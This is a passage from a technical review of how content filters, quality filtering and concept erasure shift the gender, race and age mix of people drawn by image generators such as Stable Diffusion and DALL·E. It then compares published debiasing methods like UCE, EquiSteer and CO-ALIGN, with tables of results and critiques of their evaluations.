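The calculation does not depend on why the filter removed more women. The result would be the same whether 20% of the pictures of women really were explicit, or only 4% of each group's pictures were explicit and the detector also flagged 17% of the harmless pictures of women and 1% of the harmless pictures of men. A better detector would correct the imbalance only in the second case.

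Erasing a concept from a trained model may have a smaller effect on who appears than filtering its training data. A filter deletes the whole picture, including the person in it, while an erasure method may keep the person and change the rest. For example, Safe Latent Diffusion may put a nude figure in a bikini, which leaves the mix of people the same. Most neutral prompts also rarely produce the erased content. If a model drew equal numbers of male and female doctors, and 1% of the women and none of the men were nude, deleting every nude picture would lower women's share only from 50% to 49.7%.

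### Filtering sexual and violent training images

In 2022, OpenAI described how it had removed sexual and violent pictures from the training data for DALL·E 2. To check its filters, the company trained two versions of GLIDE, another of its image generators, with identical settings, one on the unfiltered data and one on the filtered data. For the prompt "a ceo", the version trained on unfiltered data drew more men than women, and the version trained on filtered data drew almost only men.

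The company then counted words in the captions and found that filtering had reduced the frequency of "woman" by 14% and "man" by 6%. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, so pictures with "woman" in the caption disappeared at nearly three times the average rate. Most of the removed pictures did not break OpenAI's content rules, because the company had set the filters to catch as much as possible, even if that meant removing many acceptable pictures.

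These percentages are too small to explain the change in the CEOs. If there had been equal numbers of men and women to begin with, filtering at these rates would have lowered women's share to 47.8%. If 80% of the CEOs had been men, it would have raised men's share to just over 81%. The filters may have removed pictures of businesswomen at a much higher rate than other pictures of women, and guidance may then have exaggerated the difference. The word count also misses captions that don't state a person's gender, which matter most for neutral prompts. OpenAI did not say how many pictures of CEOs it had looked at, so chance may also have contributed.

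To undo the shift, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of pictures that the filters had made rarer. It trained a classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered dataset, and set

weight = P(unfiltered | image) / P(filtered | image)

If the classifier gives a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is 0.8/0.2 = 4, and the picture counts four times in training. OpenAI deliberately kept this classifier simple so that it would recognise the broad categories that the filters had thinned out. A more powerful one might have learned the filters' exact rules instead.

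With the weights, one word had a 1% reduction and the other a 1% increase. The company's post lists its earlier figures in the wrong order at this point, so it is unclear which was which. Either way, the gap between the words shrank from eight percentage points to two. GLIDE's pictures also became much more like those of the unfiltered version.

OpenAI used its own unfiltered data as the baseline and did not try to correct the skew already in it. The repaired model would therefore still draw more male than female CEOs. Weighting also cannot restore the variety of the deleted pictures, because it only makes the remaining ones count for more.

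### Why filters remove more women

OpenAI suggested two causes: the original data may have shown women in more sexualised contexts, and the filters may have been biased. Other datasets and detectors provide evidence for both.

*Multimodal datasets* (2021) reports that searching LAION-400M for "Desi" (South Asian), "Nun" or "Latina" repeatedly brought up sexual images. For each country, Schramowski and colleagues retrieved the 100 training pictures in a related collection that were closest to a caption made of the country's name and the word "body". More than 90% of the pictures for Japan were explicit, compared with a global average of 22%, and Indonesia, Thailand and India were also among the five countries with the highest shares. A filter for nudity could therefore change the racial mix as well as the gender mix. But the word "body" makes explicit results more likely, so these figures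 are weak evidence of how often pictures of Japanese doctors or teachers are explicit.

The same pattern appears in generated images. *Fantastic Targets for Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models* used a detector to look for exposed body parts in 4,703 Stable Diffusion images. Female breasts appeared most often, in over 320 images. Erasing nudity would therefore mostly affect pictures of women, but those images are only 7% of the total, even though the prompts came from a set that tends to produce offensive pictures.

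The best evidence of bias in the detectors comes from Leu, Nakashima and Garcia (2024), in *Auditing Image-based NSFW Classifiers for Content Filtering*. They tested three detectors of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content on two sets of harmless photographs of people, so every flag was a false positive. All three detectors flagged women more often than men. The gap was widest, at 17.9 percentage points, for a detector that the creators of the LAION-5B dataset supplied for filtering it. If a developer applied that detector to similar harmless photographs of equal numbers of women and men, women's share would fall to about 45% or lower.

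The same detector flagged only one of 11,685 pictures without people, so its errors depended heavily on whether a person was present. Most of the women it flagged were doing ordinary things such as eating, playing sports or posing for the camera. Few men set off the detectors, and many of those who did looked feminine or gender-nonconforming. The detectors also flagged younger people and people with lighter skin more often. A filter built on them would tend to leave a higher proportion of men, older people and people with darker skin.

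Another of the three detectors, the safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion 1.5, replaces any picture it flags with a black one. Filtering finished pictures can therefore change who appears, even if the model and its training data stay the same.

### Loosening the filters

According to its *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), OpenAI later relaxed its broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for particularly important categories, such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery. OpenAI said this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but published no figures for the effect.

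Without further measures, DALL·E 3 tended to show people who looked White, young and female. It is unclear whether the looser filters explain why so many were women, because the company did not compare two versions that differed only in their filters, as it had with GLIDE. The card also describes the defaults as similar to those of DALL·E 2, so the filters may have had only a modest influence on the mix.

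DALL·E 3 also has a form of erasure that works during generation. Early versions sometimes produced suggestive pictures from innocent prompts, most noticeably of women. When a classifier detects such a picture, the system generates a new one while steering away from what triggered the classifier. OpenAI reported that suggestive results fell to 0.7% on deliberately difficult prompts, but did not report whether the new pictures showed the same mix of people. The mix would stay the same if the steering only changes clothes and poses, but if the classifier associates women's bodies with suggestive content, steering could also replace some women with men.

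Stability AI, which develops Stable Diffusion, also made its adult-content filter less aggressive after users complained, so that it removed fewer harmless pictures, according to the company's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022). It then trained version 2.0 further with the new setting to produce version 2.1. Gupta and Brown counted 77% men in the job pictures of both version 2.1 and the earlier version 1.5, so the looser filter evidently did not leave version 2.1 with fewer women than version 1.5. Filtering may still have had an effect, which other differences between the versions could have hidden.

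### Filtering for quality

Filters unrelated to sex or violence can have the same effect. Developers of large training sets often use CLIP to score how well each picture matches its caption, and discard the pairs that match poorly. Hong, Agnew and colleagues (2024), in *Who's in and who's out?*, examined which people this step removes. They used DataComp, a public benchmark for building such datasets, and kept the 30% of pairs with the highest CLIP scores, as its creators had done.

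The researchers took a sample of 100,000 pictures and used Amazon's face-analysis software to label the roughly 11,000 that showed exactly one face. There were 42.1% more men than women before filtering and 63.9% more afterwards, so women's share fell from 41% to 38%. A second way of labelling gender, based on CLIP embeddings, gave a slightly smaller drop, from 44% to 42%.

Age made a large difference. The table shows the share of pictures that passed the filter, with ages as the software estimated them.

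| Estimated age | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 28% | 23% |
| 10–19 | 24% | 23% |
| 40–49 | 20% | 28% |
| 50–59 | 24% | 28% |
| 60–69 | 22% | 28% |

Among people aged 40 to 69, women made up only 26% before filtering and about 21% after. A generator trained on the filtered data would learn from fewer older women than the web contains, which may be one reason generated women tend to look younger than generated men.

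Hong and colleagues call this pattern exclusion amplification, because the filter removed more of the groups that were already rare. The pattern does not hold for race. White people made up 67% of the faces before filtering, but pictures of Black and Latino people passed the filter more often than pictures of White people. Only pictures of Asian people passed less often. The filter also removed more captions with words such as "lesbian" and "transgender", and favoured English text and Western websites.

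These results show which pictures the filter removed, but not whether it removed them because of who was in them. For example, the filter may have kept more pictures of some groups because those groups appear more often on websites with careful captions. The researchers also did not train an image generator on the filtered data. The finding still matters for image generators because Stable Diffusion was trained on the LAION datasets, whose creators filtered them in much the same way.

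### Damage to related concepts

Erasing a concept can also damage others that overlap with it inside the model. Erasing nudity might therefore make the model worse at drawing women even when they are fully clothed.

Two benchmarks show how common this kind of damage is. In *Erasing More Than Intended?*, Amara, Humayun and colleagues (2025) erased one concept at a time from Stable Diffusion and tested the model on related ones, such as tigers after erasing "cat". They also tested pairs that people often mention together, such as the sun and the moon. The table shows how often CLIP recognised the related concept in the pictures.

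| Model | Similar objects | Similar artists | Common pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85% | 69% | 89% |
| UCE | 83% | 61% | 86% |
| MACE | 66% | 49% | 71% |
| ESD | 66% | 40% | 71% |
| AdvUnlearn | 64% | 27% | 65% |
| Receler | 65% | 23% | 58% |

The results for common pairs are the most relevant here. The sun and the moon do not look much alike, yet erasing one often damaged the other. A group of people could be linked in the same way to the objects or clothes that usually appear with them.

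Listing related concepts to preserve helped only partly. When Amara and colleagues erased cats while preserving tigers and panthers, the model generated better tigers but also began to generate cats again. A developer who tried to preserve the concept of women while erasing nudity might face the same trade-off.

Saha, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, tested six erasure methods on 79 kinds of object in different sizes, colours and materials. The model drew the concepts it was supposed to keep about 92% of the time before erasure and 53% to 68% of the time afterwards. Erasure did the most damage to the concepts most similar to the erased one.

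They also found that an erased object's attributes can move to something else in the picture. After they erased "couch", a prompt for a blue couch and a potted plant produced blue plants. The second object took on the first one's attribute in about 35% of pictures from the original model, and in 52% to 61% after erasure.

Neither benchmark measures who appears, and Saha and colleagues left out the category "person". The results make it plausible that erasing other content changes the mix of people, but they cannot show by how much or which groups it would favour.

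### Bias scores after erasure

Researchers have seldom tested for this side effect directly. *EMMA* (Wei, Nakashima and Garcia, 2025) compares its benchmark with 19 other papers that introduce erasure methods or tests, and of those, only the UCE paper had measured gender or ethnic bias. The *EMMA* benchmark covers 206 concepts: 79 objects, 50 celebrities, 40 art styles, 30 logos and seven kinds of unsafe content. The researchers erased these concepts with five methods and measured the effect on bias for 45 of them.

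The bias score is similar to the association score that Wang and colleagues used in *T2IAT*. It compares pictures from three versions of a prompt, such as "a person walking down a street while holding an umbrella" and the same sentence with "a man" or "a woman". The researchers used CLIP to measure how much more the neutral picture resembled the man's picture than the woman's, and averaged the differences. In one example, the neutral picture had a similarity of 0.765 to the man's picture and 0.750 to the woman's, which gives a score of 0.015. The ethnicity scores work the same way, with White people in place of men and Black or Asian people in place of women.

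The score doesn't count people, so nobody can convert it into a share of women. It also depends on clothes, backgrounds and anything else CLIP detects. The example prompts describe everyday scenes, such as people flying kites, and don't name jobs, so the results provide little evidence about doctors or CEOs.

The next table gives each original model's scores and the range of scores across the five domains after erasure. MACE and Concept Ablation redirect the erased concept to a replacement, as UCE does, while Forget-Me-Not trains the model to ignore the concept's name.

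| Model | Gender | Black | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 0.005 | 0.031 | 0.021 |
| with ESD | 0.007 to 0.014 | 0.024 to 0.028 | 0.015 to 0.021 |
| with Concept Ablation | 0.000 to 0.012 | 0.032 to 0.039 | 0.022 to 0.028 |
| with UCE | 0.002 to 0.009 | 0.029 to 0.039 | 0.018 to 0.035 |
| with MACE | 0.004 to 0.010 | 0.026 to 0.037 | 0.020 to 0.028 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 0.009 | 0.052 | 0.067 |
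| with Forget-Me-Not | −0.002 to 0.002 | 0.027 to 0.035 | 0.037 to 0.042 |

ESD raised the gender score in all five domains, and Forget-Me-Not lowered every score. The paper describes the other three methods as mixed.

The paper's further claim that ESD consistently amplified ethnic bias appears to be a mistake, because its own table contradicts it. ESD's scores for Black people were lower than the original model's in every domain, and its scores for Asian people were lower or the same. Concept Ablation was the method that raised both ethnicity scores in every domain. The supplement to the conference version repeats the test with SSIM, which compares the visual structure of two pictures instead of their meaning, and in that test ESD lowered both ethnicity scores in every domain.

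The SSIM results also weaken the claim about gender. By that measure, ESD lowered the gender score in four domains and raised it only for art styles, from 0.051 to 0.052.

#### Are the differences larger than chance?

*EMMA* gives no margins of error for its bias scores, but we can estimate them roughly from the supplement, which shows 12 individual comparisons for gender. Their scores range from −0.22 to 0.12, with a standard deviation of about 0.09. The researchers used 15 sets of prompts and generated ten images per prompt, which makes 150 comparisons for the original model. If the 12 examples are typical, the standard error of that model's average is about 0.008, which is larger than its gender score of 0.005 and nearly as large as ESD's biggest increase, 0.009. The examples may be more extreme than most, since the researchers chose them as illustrations, but the true error would have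 to be several times smaller to make the increases convincing.

ESD's score rose in all five domains, but this is weaker evidence than it seems because every comparison uses the same figure for the original model, 0.005. If that figure is too low by chance, all five increases are too large.

The researchers accept that the numerical differences may look small but argue that individual cases can be striking. For a prompt about two people riding an elephant, the original model's picture was closer to the picture of women (a score of −0.106). After ESD erased "cat", it was closer to the picture of men (0.092). But the average changes by less than 0.01, so a change of about 0.2 in one picture mainly shows how much single pictures vary.

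#### What could explain the pattern?

ESD's gender score rose least when unsafe content was erased, to 0.007, and most when everyday objects were erased, to 0.014. These results do not fit the idea that bias rises because women's pictures contain more of the erased content, since the score should then have risen most for unsafe content. However, only one of the seven unsafe categories was sexual, so *EMMA* is not a strong test of erasing nudity. The averages could also hide effects that cancel out, for example if erasing "tie" made men rarer and erasing "handbag" made women rarer.

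Wei and colleagues suggest that methods with more training steps cause larger shifts. But Forget-Me-Not, which used only 35 steps compared with 200 for ESD, changed the ethnicity scores the most.

Forget-Me-Not's lower scores may not mean less bias either. It hardly erased objects, but it reduced the model's accuracy on unrelated objects from 93% to 75%. A model that follows prompts less well may draw "a man", "a woman" and "a person" more alike, which moves the score towards zero even if the people in the neutral pictures have not changed. Forget-Me-Not was also the only method tested on Stable Diffusion 2.1, where the ethnicity scores started further from zero and so could fall more.

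Both base models date from 2022, so the results may not apply to newer generators. In April 2026, Haruna and colleagues still described the effects of unlearning on fairness as "largely underexplored."

Researchers could run a simple, direct test by erasing nudity from a current model, generating pictures from neutral prompts before and after, and having people label the perceived gender, race and age. They would need about 1,000 pictures from each version to distinguish a fall in the share of women from 50% to 45.7% from chance. Erasing "tie" and "handbag" separately would also show whether the group that appears more often with an object becomes rarer when that object is erased.

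## How do methods that aim at a chosen mix of people work?

The weight edit that UCE uses for erasure can also change who appears in pictures of a profession. Instead of replacing the output for "doctor" with that of an anchor concept, Gandikota and colleagues keep it and add or subtract measured amounts of each group:

v* = W_old · (c + α₁a₁ + α₂a₂ + …)

Here c is the embedding of "doctor", a₁ and a₂ are the embeddings of words such as "male" and "female", and α₁ and α₂ are their strengths.

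### Adjusting an edit until the mix is right

Each profession starts with a different skew, so UCE finds the strengths by trial. The user supplies a list of professions, a list of groups and a target mix. The program then repeats these steps:

1. It generates sample images for each profession and uses CLIP to count the groups.
2. If every group is within five percentage points of its target, the program moves the profession to the preserve list, which tells later edits to leave it alone.
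3. For each remaining profession, it sets every group's strength in proportion to that group's shortfall, α = η · (target share − current share), where η is the step size.
4. It edits the cross-attention weights for all the remaining professions at once.

Suppose 90% of the doctors are men and the target is 50%. Women are 40 points short, so with η = 1 the program adds 0.4 times "female" and subtracts 0.4 times "male". If the next sample shows 70% men, it makes a further edit half as strong. Unlike suppressing a group, this method sets a target and measures the mix repeatedly. The published pseudocode subtracts the target share from the observed share, which would favour the majority unless η were negative.

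UCE grew out of an earlier method called TIME, which also edits the cross-attention weights. A TIME user gives a prompt that leaves something unstated, such as "a pack of roses", and a second prompt that states it, such as "a pack of blue roses". The program then makes the first prompt behave more like the second by minimising

Σ ‖W·cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + λ‖W − W_old‖²

The second term in TIME's objective penalises every change to the weights, with strength λ. This limits the overall damage but doesn't protect specific concepts, so an edit that makes more doctors female may also make more teachers female. UCE adds a list of concepts to preserve. TIME also handles only two groups at a time.

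Gandikota and colleagues compared the methods on 35 professions with a target of half women and half men. The table shows the relative deviation from that target, where 0 is an exact match.

| Profession | Original | TIME | TIME with a preserve list | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Librarian | 0.86 | 0.26 | 0.35 | 0.07 |
| Sheriff | 0.99 | 0.22 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Analyst | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 0.20 |
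| Doctor | 0.78 | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.20 |
| Average of 35 | 0.67 | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.22 |

UCE's average of 0.22 means a typical profession ended up 11 points from an even split, more than twice the loop's tolerance. Small samples may have made some professions look finished before they were. The preserve list also discourages changes without preventing them, so later edits can still shift a finished profession.

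The researchers also combined debiasing with erasing artists' styles and nudity in one model. The average deviation was 0.27, so the erasures interfered with the debiasing only a little.

### Training on the mix in a batch

A skew is only visible across a set of pictures, but training has to specify what should change in each one. Shen, Du and colleagues (2024) solved this in *Finetuning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models for Fairness* by giving each picture in a batch a target label, chosen so that the labels together match the target mix and as few pictures as possible have to change.

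The model generates a batch of pictures from one prompt, and a classifier estimates the gender of each face. The program then draws one random label per picture from the target mix. For an even split, each label is equally likely to be "woman" or "man". The program assigns these labels to match the classifier's estimates as closely as possible, so the "woman" labels go first to the faces rated most likely to be women. Averaging the assignments over all possible draws gives each picture a most likely label and a confidence in that label.

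Here is how that works for a batch of four, if the program ignores labels with a confidence below 80%.

| Picture | Classifier's probability of "man" | Chance of the label "woman" | Training label |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 94% | Woman |
| B | 90% | 69% | None |
| C | 95% | 31% | None |
| D | 99% | 6% | Man |

Picture A gets the label "man" only if all four coins come up "man", which happens once in 16 draws. Training therefore turns A into a clearer picture of a woman and leaves D as a man. In the batches of 24 that the researchers used for gender, this rule would label ten pictures "woman" and ten "man", and skip the four in the middle. The loss is

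L = (1/N) · Σ 1[cᵢ ≥ C] · CE(h(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where N is the batch size, h(xᵢ) is the classifier's estimate for picture xᵢ, yᵢ is the training label, cᵢ is the confidence and C is the threshold. CE is the cross-entropy, which is small when the classifier agrees with the label. Two further terms keep each picture similar to the one the original model makes from the same noise, and keep the faces realistic.

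The correction has to pass back through about 20 denoising steps. The exact calculation multiplies the steps' effects together, so the numbers become extremely large. In a simple trial, the loss had not fallen after 1,000 rounds. Shen and colleagues got the training to work by dropping the links between steps and giving every step equal weight.

One method fine-tunes the text encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on prompts for 1,000 occupations. Bias is scored as the difference between the groups' shares, averaged over all pairs of groups. In tests on 50 other occupations, balancing gender alone lowered the gender score from 0.67 to 0.23. Balancing gender and race together lowered it to 0.16, which is a split of 58 to 42, and lowered the race score from 0.42 to 0.09. The highest possible race score is 0.5, because there are four groups. Even a perfectly balanced model would average about 0.06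 for gender on samples of 160 images.

The loss works with any target mix. Shen and colleagues set a target of 75% young and 25% old people in every occupation while also balancing gender and race, and 24.8% of the generated people were old. The original model already averaged 20.2%, but the share varied widely between occupations, and senators were always old. The standard deviation across occupations fell from 26 percentage points to 9. "Old" begins at about 40 in this test, so we can infer little from it about people in their seventies.

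A model trained against a classifier may learn to produce images that the classifier mislabels. When Shen and colleagues fine-tuned the image network instead of the text encoder, the gender score was about as good (0.22), but skin looked less natural, and the classifier labeled some faces as one gender when they looked like the other to people. They therefore recommend changing the text encoder or the prompt. Training just five artificial words to put in front of each prompt reduced the gender score to 0.24.

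### Guiding a batch during generation

*Balancing Act* (Parihar, Bhat and colleagues, 2024) presents distribution guidance, a method that corrects pictures while the model generates them, without changing the model's weights. It uses the narrowest layer of the U-Net, the image network in older versions of Stable Diffusion. The numbers in this layer contain enough information about the unfinished picture for a very simple classifier to predict gender from them.

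The researchers trained this classifier on 10,000 generated pictures from the prompts "a photo of a male" and "a photo of a female". The model then generates a batch of pictures together, typically 100. At each step the program adds up the classifier's probabilities to estimate the batch's mix, measures its distance L from the target mix, and nudges the numbers h for each picture in the direction that reduces the distance:

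h_new = h − γ · ∇L

The strength γ sets the size of the nudge. Distribution guidance mostly changes faces close to the borderline between genders. Assigning each picture a gender in advance would be simpler, but some facial features have already formed by the time the classifier can classify a face, and forcing a clearly female face to become male often distorted it.

Parihar and colleagues measure fairness discrepancy, the straight-line distance between the output mix and the target mix. When there are two groups and the target is an even split, dividing the discrepancy by √2 gives how far each group's share is from 50%. On that scale, their method brought Stable Diffusion 1.5's images of doctors from 25 percentage points off to 1, and its images of firefighters from 17 to 7. The method also moved a separate face generator towards uneven targets. With a target of 80% men, the discrepancy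 fell from 0.478 to 0.168, and with a target of 90% Black people (a category that included everyone with brown skin), it fell from 0.734 to 0.325.

This method does little for someone who wants a single picture, because one face can match an even target only if the classifier assigns it equal probability of belonging to each group. A batch of 100 could in principle match the target the same way, with 100 ambiguous faces.

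*Fully Unsupervised Self-debiasing of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Korada, Lolla and Biswas, 2025) adapts the idea so that nobody has to name the groups. Its method, SelfDebias, first generates 2,000 pictures from a general prompt. It trains a small network to predict, from the same layer of the U-Net, the CLIP embedding of the finished picture. It then sorts the predictions into clusters of similar pictures and splits large clusters into smaller ones. During generation, it nudges each batch until the pictures spread over the clusters in fixed proportions, with less weight on the smaller subdivisions.

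Spreading images evenly over clusters balances gender only if the clusters happen to match gender. Two clusters of faces did match it, and the gender discrepancy fell from 0.317 to 0.009. With more clusters, one contained mainly men, another mainly people with darker skin and another mainly people who looked Asian, while two were mixed. The discrepancy then fell from 0.387 to 0.237 for race and from 0.488 to 0.272 for age, but image quality got worse (the FID rose from 72 to 87).

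SelfDebias evens out whatever varies most, whether or not it has to do with fairness. For the prompt "a peaceful moment", it reduced the number of scenes without people from 20 out of 32 to 16 out of 32. This could be useful when nobody knows which skew to look for, but a user who wants 40% women has no direct way to request that share.

### Choosing a group for each picture

Steering each picture towards a randomly chosen group removes the need for batches. *EquiSteer* (Gaintseva, Achara and colleagues, 2026) in effect steers each picture towards a man or a woman with equal probability. If the steering always works, about half the people will be women, whether the model originally drew 1% women or 60%. The method therefore does not have to measure the original skew or find a separate steering strength for every profession.

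EquiSteer builds on an erasure method called CASteer. Both use a steering vector, a list of numbers that represents a concept in the output of a cross-attention layer. CASteer subtracts the vector to suppress the concept, and EquiSteer adds it to make a group appear. To find the gender vectors, the program compares the layer's outputs for 126 pairs of prompts, such as "a man playing guitar" and "a woman playing guitar". During generation it calculates

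new output = (I − UUᵀ) · output + α · s

The matrix U contains the directions for all the groups, so the first term removes any existing lean towards men or women. The vector s represents the chosen group, and α is the strength typical of prompts that name it.

The first term is a projection like those that barely changed the skew when researchers used them alone. The second term, an added vector, accounts for most of the improvement. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the average distance from an even split over eight professions was 40.3 points. Adding the vector alone reduced it to 16.5, and using both terms reduced it to 9.5. The full method, which also has a gate that skips prompts with a stated gender, reduced it to 5.1. It is unclear why the gate would improve the results for neutral prompts, since it can only cancel corrections.

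| Group | Original | EquiSteer |
|---|---|---|
| Women among CEOs | 3% | 48% |
| Women among pilots | 15% | 42% |
| Women among technicians | 1% | 38% |
| Men among nurses | 1% | 43% |

The shortfalls show how often the image didn't match the result of the coin toss. If every attempt to draw a female nurse succeeded, 43% men means that about 86% of the attempts to draw a male nurse succeeded.

The 5.1-point figure may be a best case. In a separate experiment in the same paper, with 100 images per profession, the same default settings left Stable Diffusion 1.5 25.3 points from an even split. Chance alone cannot explain a 20-point difference. The wording of the prompt also affects the gap. With SDXL, it was 7.5 points for "A photo of a nurse" and similar prompts, but 17 to 18 points in a test whose prompts began with "Generate a photo of a face of".

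### Making two versions of a concept equally close

Mansi, Kori and Leofante (2026) note in *Efficient bias mitigation in T2I diffusion models using Concept Graphs* that the embedding of "nurse" is closer to that of "female nurse" than to that of "male nurse". Their method, CO-ALIGN, fine-tunes the model until the embedding of "nurse" is equally close to both.

A concept graph records how similar each concept is to the others. In the text encoder, the researchers measure this similarity by comparing embeddings. The image network has no single embedding for "nurse", so they calculate which cross-attention weights most affect how well a picture matches the word, and compare that pattern with the one for "male nurse". They adjust the text encoder first. After this stage alone, the pictures often no longer showed a nurse, because the image network could not interpret the altered embeddings. Adjusting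 the image network next fixed this.

CO-ALIGN relies on the assumption that equal closeness produces equal numbers of people, and it never counts them during training. The assumption is not generally safe, since Debias-VL brought the male and female versions of prompts much closer together but hardly changed the pictures. CO-ALIGN still had strong results, perhaps because it also changes the image network. Over four occupations, the fairness discrepancy fell from 0.564 to 0.032 for gender, from 0.558 to 0.043 for race and from 0.752 to 0.054 for age. Since the method is built around equal closeness, it offers no obvious way to aim for an unequal mix.

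### What happens to "a male doctor"?

A debiased model should still draw a man when the prompt asks for one. EquiSteer is the only one of these methods that checks the prompt for this. At the first denoising step, it measures how strongly the output of one cross-attention layer points along each steering vector. "A male doctor" produces a much stronger match with the male vector than "a doctor" does. If the match is above a threshold, EquiSteer leaves the picture alone. The threshold is halfway between the average match for prompts that state a gender and the average for those that do not.

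A higher threshold corrects more neutral prompts but also overrides more of the explicit ones. In SANA, a newer image generator, doubling the threshold narrowed the gap for neutral prompts from 15.3 to 6.5 points. But the model then drew the requested gender only 56% of the time when asked for men and 59% when asked for women, down from 100%.

UCE and fine-tuning have no such check. UCE changes how the word "doctor" affects the picture, but "male" still has its own effect. Shen and colleagues trained only on prompts that did not specify a gender, and relied on the model to keep responding correctly to the word "male". Gaintseva and colleagues tested how often each model drew a man when the prompt specified one.

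| Model | "A male doctor" | "A male nurse" | Average of eight professions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| with UCE | 99% | 54% | 87% |
| with fine-tuning | 98% | 93% | 95% |
| with EquiSteer | 100% | 99% | 99% |

UCE's result for male nurses is suspicious, because debiasing "nurse" adds "male" to the word, which should make male nurses easier to get. The UCE model in this test also matched its prompts far worse than the original model did (a CLIP score of 18.1 against 26.4), so the run was probably faulty. Even so, debiasing methods can override what a prompt asks for. Fair Diffusion, an older method that adds a gender at random when it recognises an occupation, drew a man for only 47% of the prompts that asked for one.

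Distribution guidance and SelfDebias push every batch towards their targets, regardless of the prompt. A user who wants 100 images of male doctors has to switch them off or, with distribution guidance, set the target to 100% men. CO-ALIGN keeps "male nurse" and "female nurse" unchanged while it adjusts "nurse", which should protect requests that name a group, but its main experiments used only neutral prompts.

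### Balancing one attribute can skew another

Gandikota and colleagues generated 100 images for each of several racial groups and found that 48% of the people in images of "a black person" were male, compared with 96% for "a native american person". Adding Native American people to pictures of a profession could therefore add men. If a fifth of the people were Native American, with 96% of them male, and the rest were evenly split between men and women, 59% of all the people would be men.

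Shen and colleagues observed this kind of side effect. Balancing race alone raised their gender bias score from 0.67 to 0.74, meaning the more common gender's average share rose from about 84% to 87%. Balancing gender and race together reduced the share of old people from 20.2% to 14.7%. The loss did not include age, so training did not counteract this change.

The remedy is to set targets for combinations of traits. Shen and colleagues balanced all eight combinations of two genders and four racial groups, then set the age target within each one. With only an overall age target, the model could have met it by generating young White women and old Black men.

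EquiSteer instead draws a value for each attribute separately and applies the corrections one after another. On SDXL it balanced gender, race, age and body type in the same pictures, and the gender gap fell to 1.2 points, a smaller gap than when it corrected gender alone. The paper concludes that adding attributes does not materially worsen the others. Its results for SANA support this less clearly. The average deviation for race rose from 7.4 to 11.1 points when age and body type were added to gender and race, though it was still less than half the original 23.7.

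### Several people in one picture

Shen and colleagues trained their model on pictures of one person, then asked it for pictures of two or three. The gender score improved from 0.43 to 0.18 for pairs and from 0.42 to 0.16 for groups of three. The race score improved from 0.45 to 0.15 for pairs and from 0.44 to 0.19 for groups of three. Both scores pool every face from all the pictures, so they don't measure whether each picture showed a mix of people.

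EquiSteer is likely to make the people in a picture match, because it makes one random choice per picture and adds the same vector to every region. In its own tests on prompts such as "A photo of a CEO and a nurse working together", the gender gap fell from 26.2 to 4.5 points in SDXL and from 29.5 to 15.5 in SANA. But those tests used one gender reading for the whole picture, so they could not detect the problem that Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön found in such methods, that people within a scene become more alike. The gate also applies to the whole picture, so with the prompt "a male doctor and a nurse" it may leave the nurse uncorrected as well as the doctor.

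### How do the methods compare?

The studies use three different scores for gender balance, so the next table converts them all to the distance from an even split, in percentage points. The conversions from fairness discrepancy are approximate because that score averages the classifier's probabilities instead of counting people.

| Method | What it changes | Possible targets | Needs a group classifier? | Attributes tested | Gender gap | Main cost |
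|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TIME | Cross-attention weights | None, only a direction | No | Gender | 34 → 22 | One calculation |
| UCE | Cross-attention weights | Any mix | Yes, while editing | Gender, race by eye | 34 → 11 | Rounds of sample images |
| Fine-tuning | Text encoder | Any mix | Yes, in training | Gender, race, age | 34 → 12 | About 48 hours on eight high-end processors |
| Distribution guidance | Activations in the U-Net | Any mix | Yes, at every step | Gender, race, age | 25 → 1 for doctors, 17 → 7 for firefighters | 10,000 training images, then large batches |
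| SelfDebias | Activations in the U-Net | A mix of clusters | No | Gender, race, age | 22 → 1 for faces | 2,000 images, then batches |
| EquiSteer | Cross-attention outputs | Any mix, tested with equal shares | No | Gender, race, age, body type, glasses | 40 → 5 | Calibration, slightly slower generation |
| CO-ALIGN | Text encoder and image network | Equal shares | No | Gender, race, age | 40 → 2 | Fine-tuning |

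The last two columns don't reliably show which method is best, because the tests cover between one and 50 prompts and start from different skews. Except for TIME, the results also come from each method's own developers. When other researchers tested three of the methods, the results varied widely.

| Tested by | UCE | Fine-tuning | Distribution guidance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its developers | 34 → 11 | 34 → 12 | 25 → 1 (doctors) |
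| Shen and colleagues | 34 → 30 | | |
| Korada and colleagues | 22 → 2 (faces) | | |
| Gaintseva and colleagues | 40 → 40 | 40 → 26 | |
| Mansi and colleagues | 40 → 29 | 40 → 4 | 40 → 16 |

UCE's results in the table range from almost perfect to useless. It tunes each profession on its list separately, so the results depend heavily on which professions the testers listed and how many rounds they ran. Everyone in the table except UCE's developers was also comparing it with their own method, and had less reason to get the best out of it.

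Comparisons on race and age are even less reliable. Korada and colleagues report that distribution guidance cut the discrepancy for race by about half, from 0.387 to 0.188, while Mansi and colleagues found almost no change, from 0.558 to 0.544. The original paper doesn't resolve this disagreement, because its table for race and age repeats numbers from another table. Mansi and colleagues also report a poor score for fine-tuning on age (0.746, compared with 0.752 originally), but they seem to have used a version not trained on age.

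The most detailed results for age come from Gaintseva and colleagues. SANA originally drew every CEO as middle-aged, but with EquiSteer it drew 28% as young, 44% as middle-aged and 28% as elderly. The method worked less well for teachers, 70% of whom were still middle-aged. For race, the average deviation from equal shares for five groups fell from 17.2 to 4.2 points in SDXL and from 17.8 to 3.9 in SANA. These figures rely on labels from CLIP, which often gets race and age wrong. The researchers therefore also used labels from GPT-4o, which they validated against two people's labels for 600 images. EquiSteer's improvements were at least as large by GPT-4o's labels as by CLIP's.

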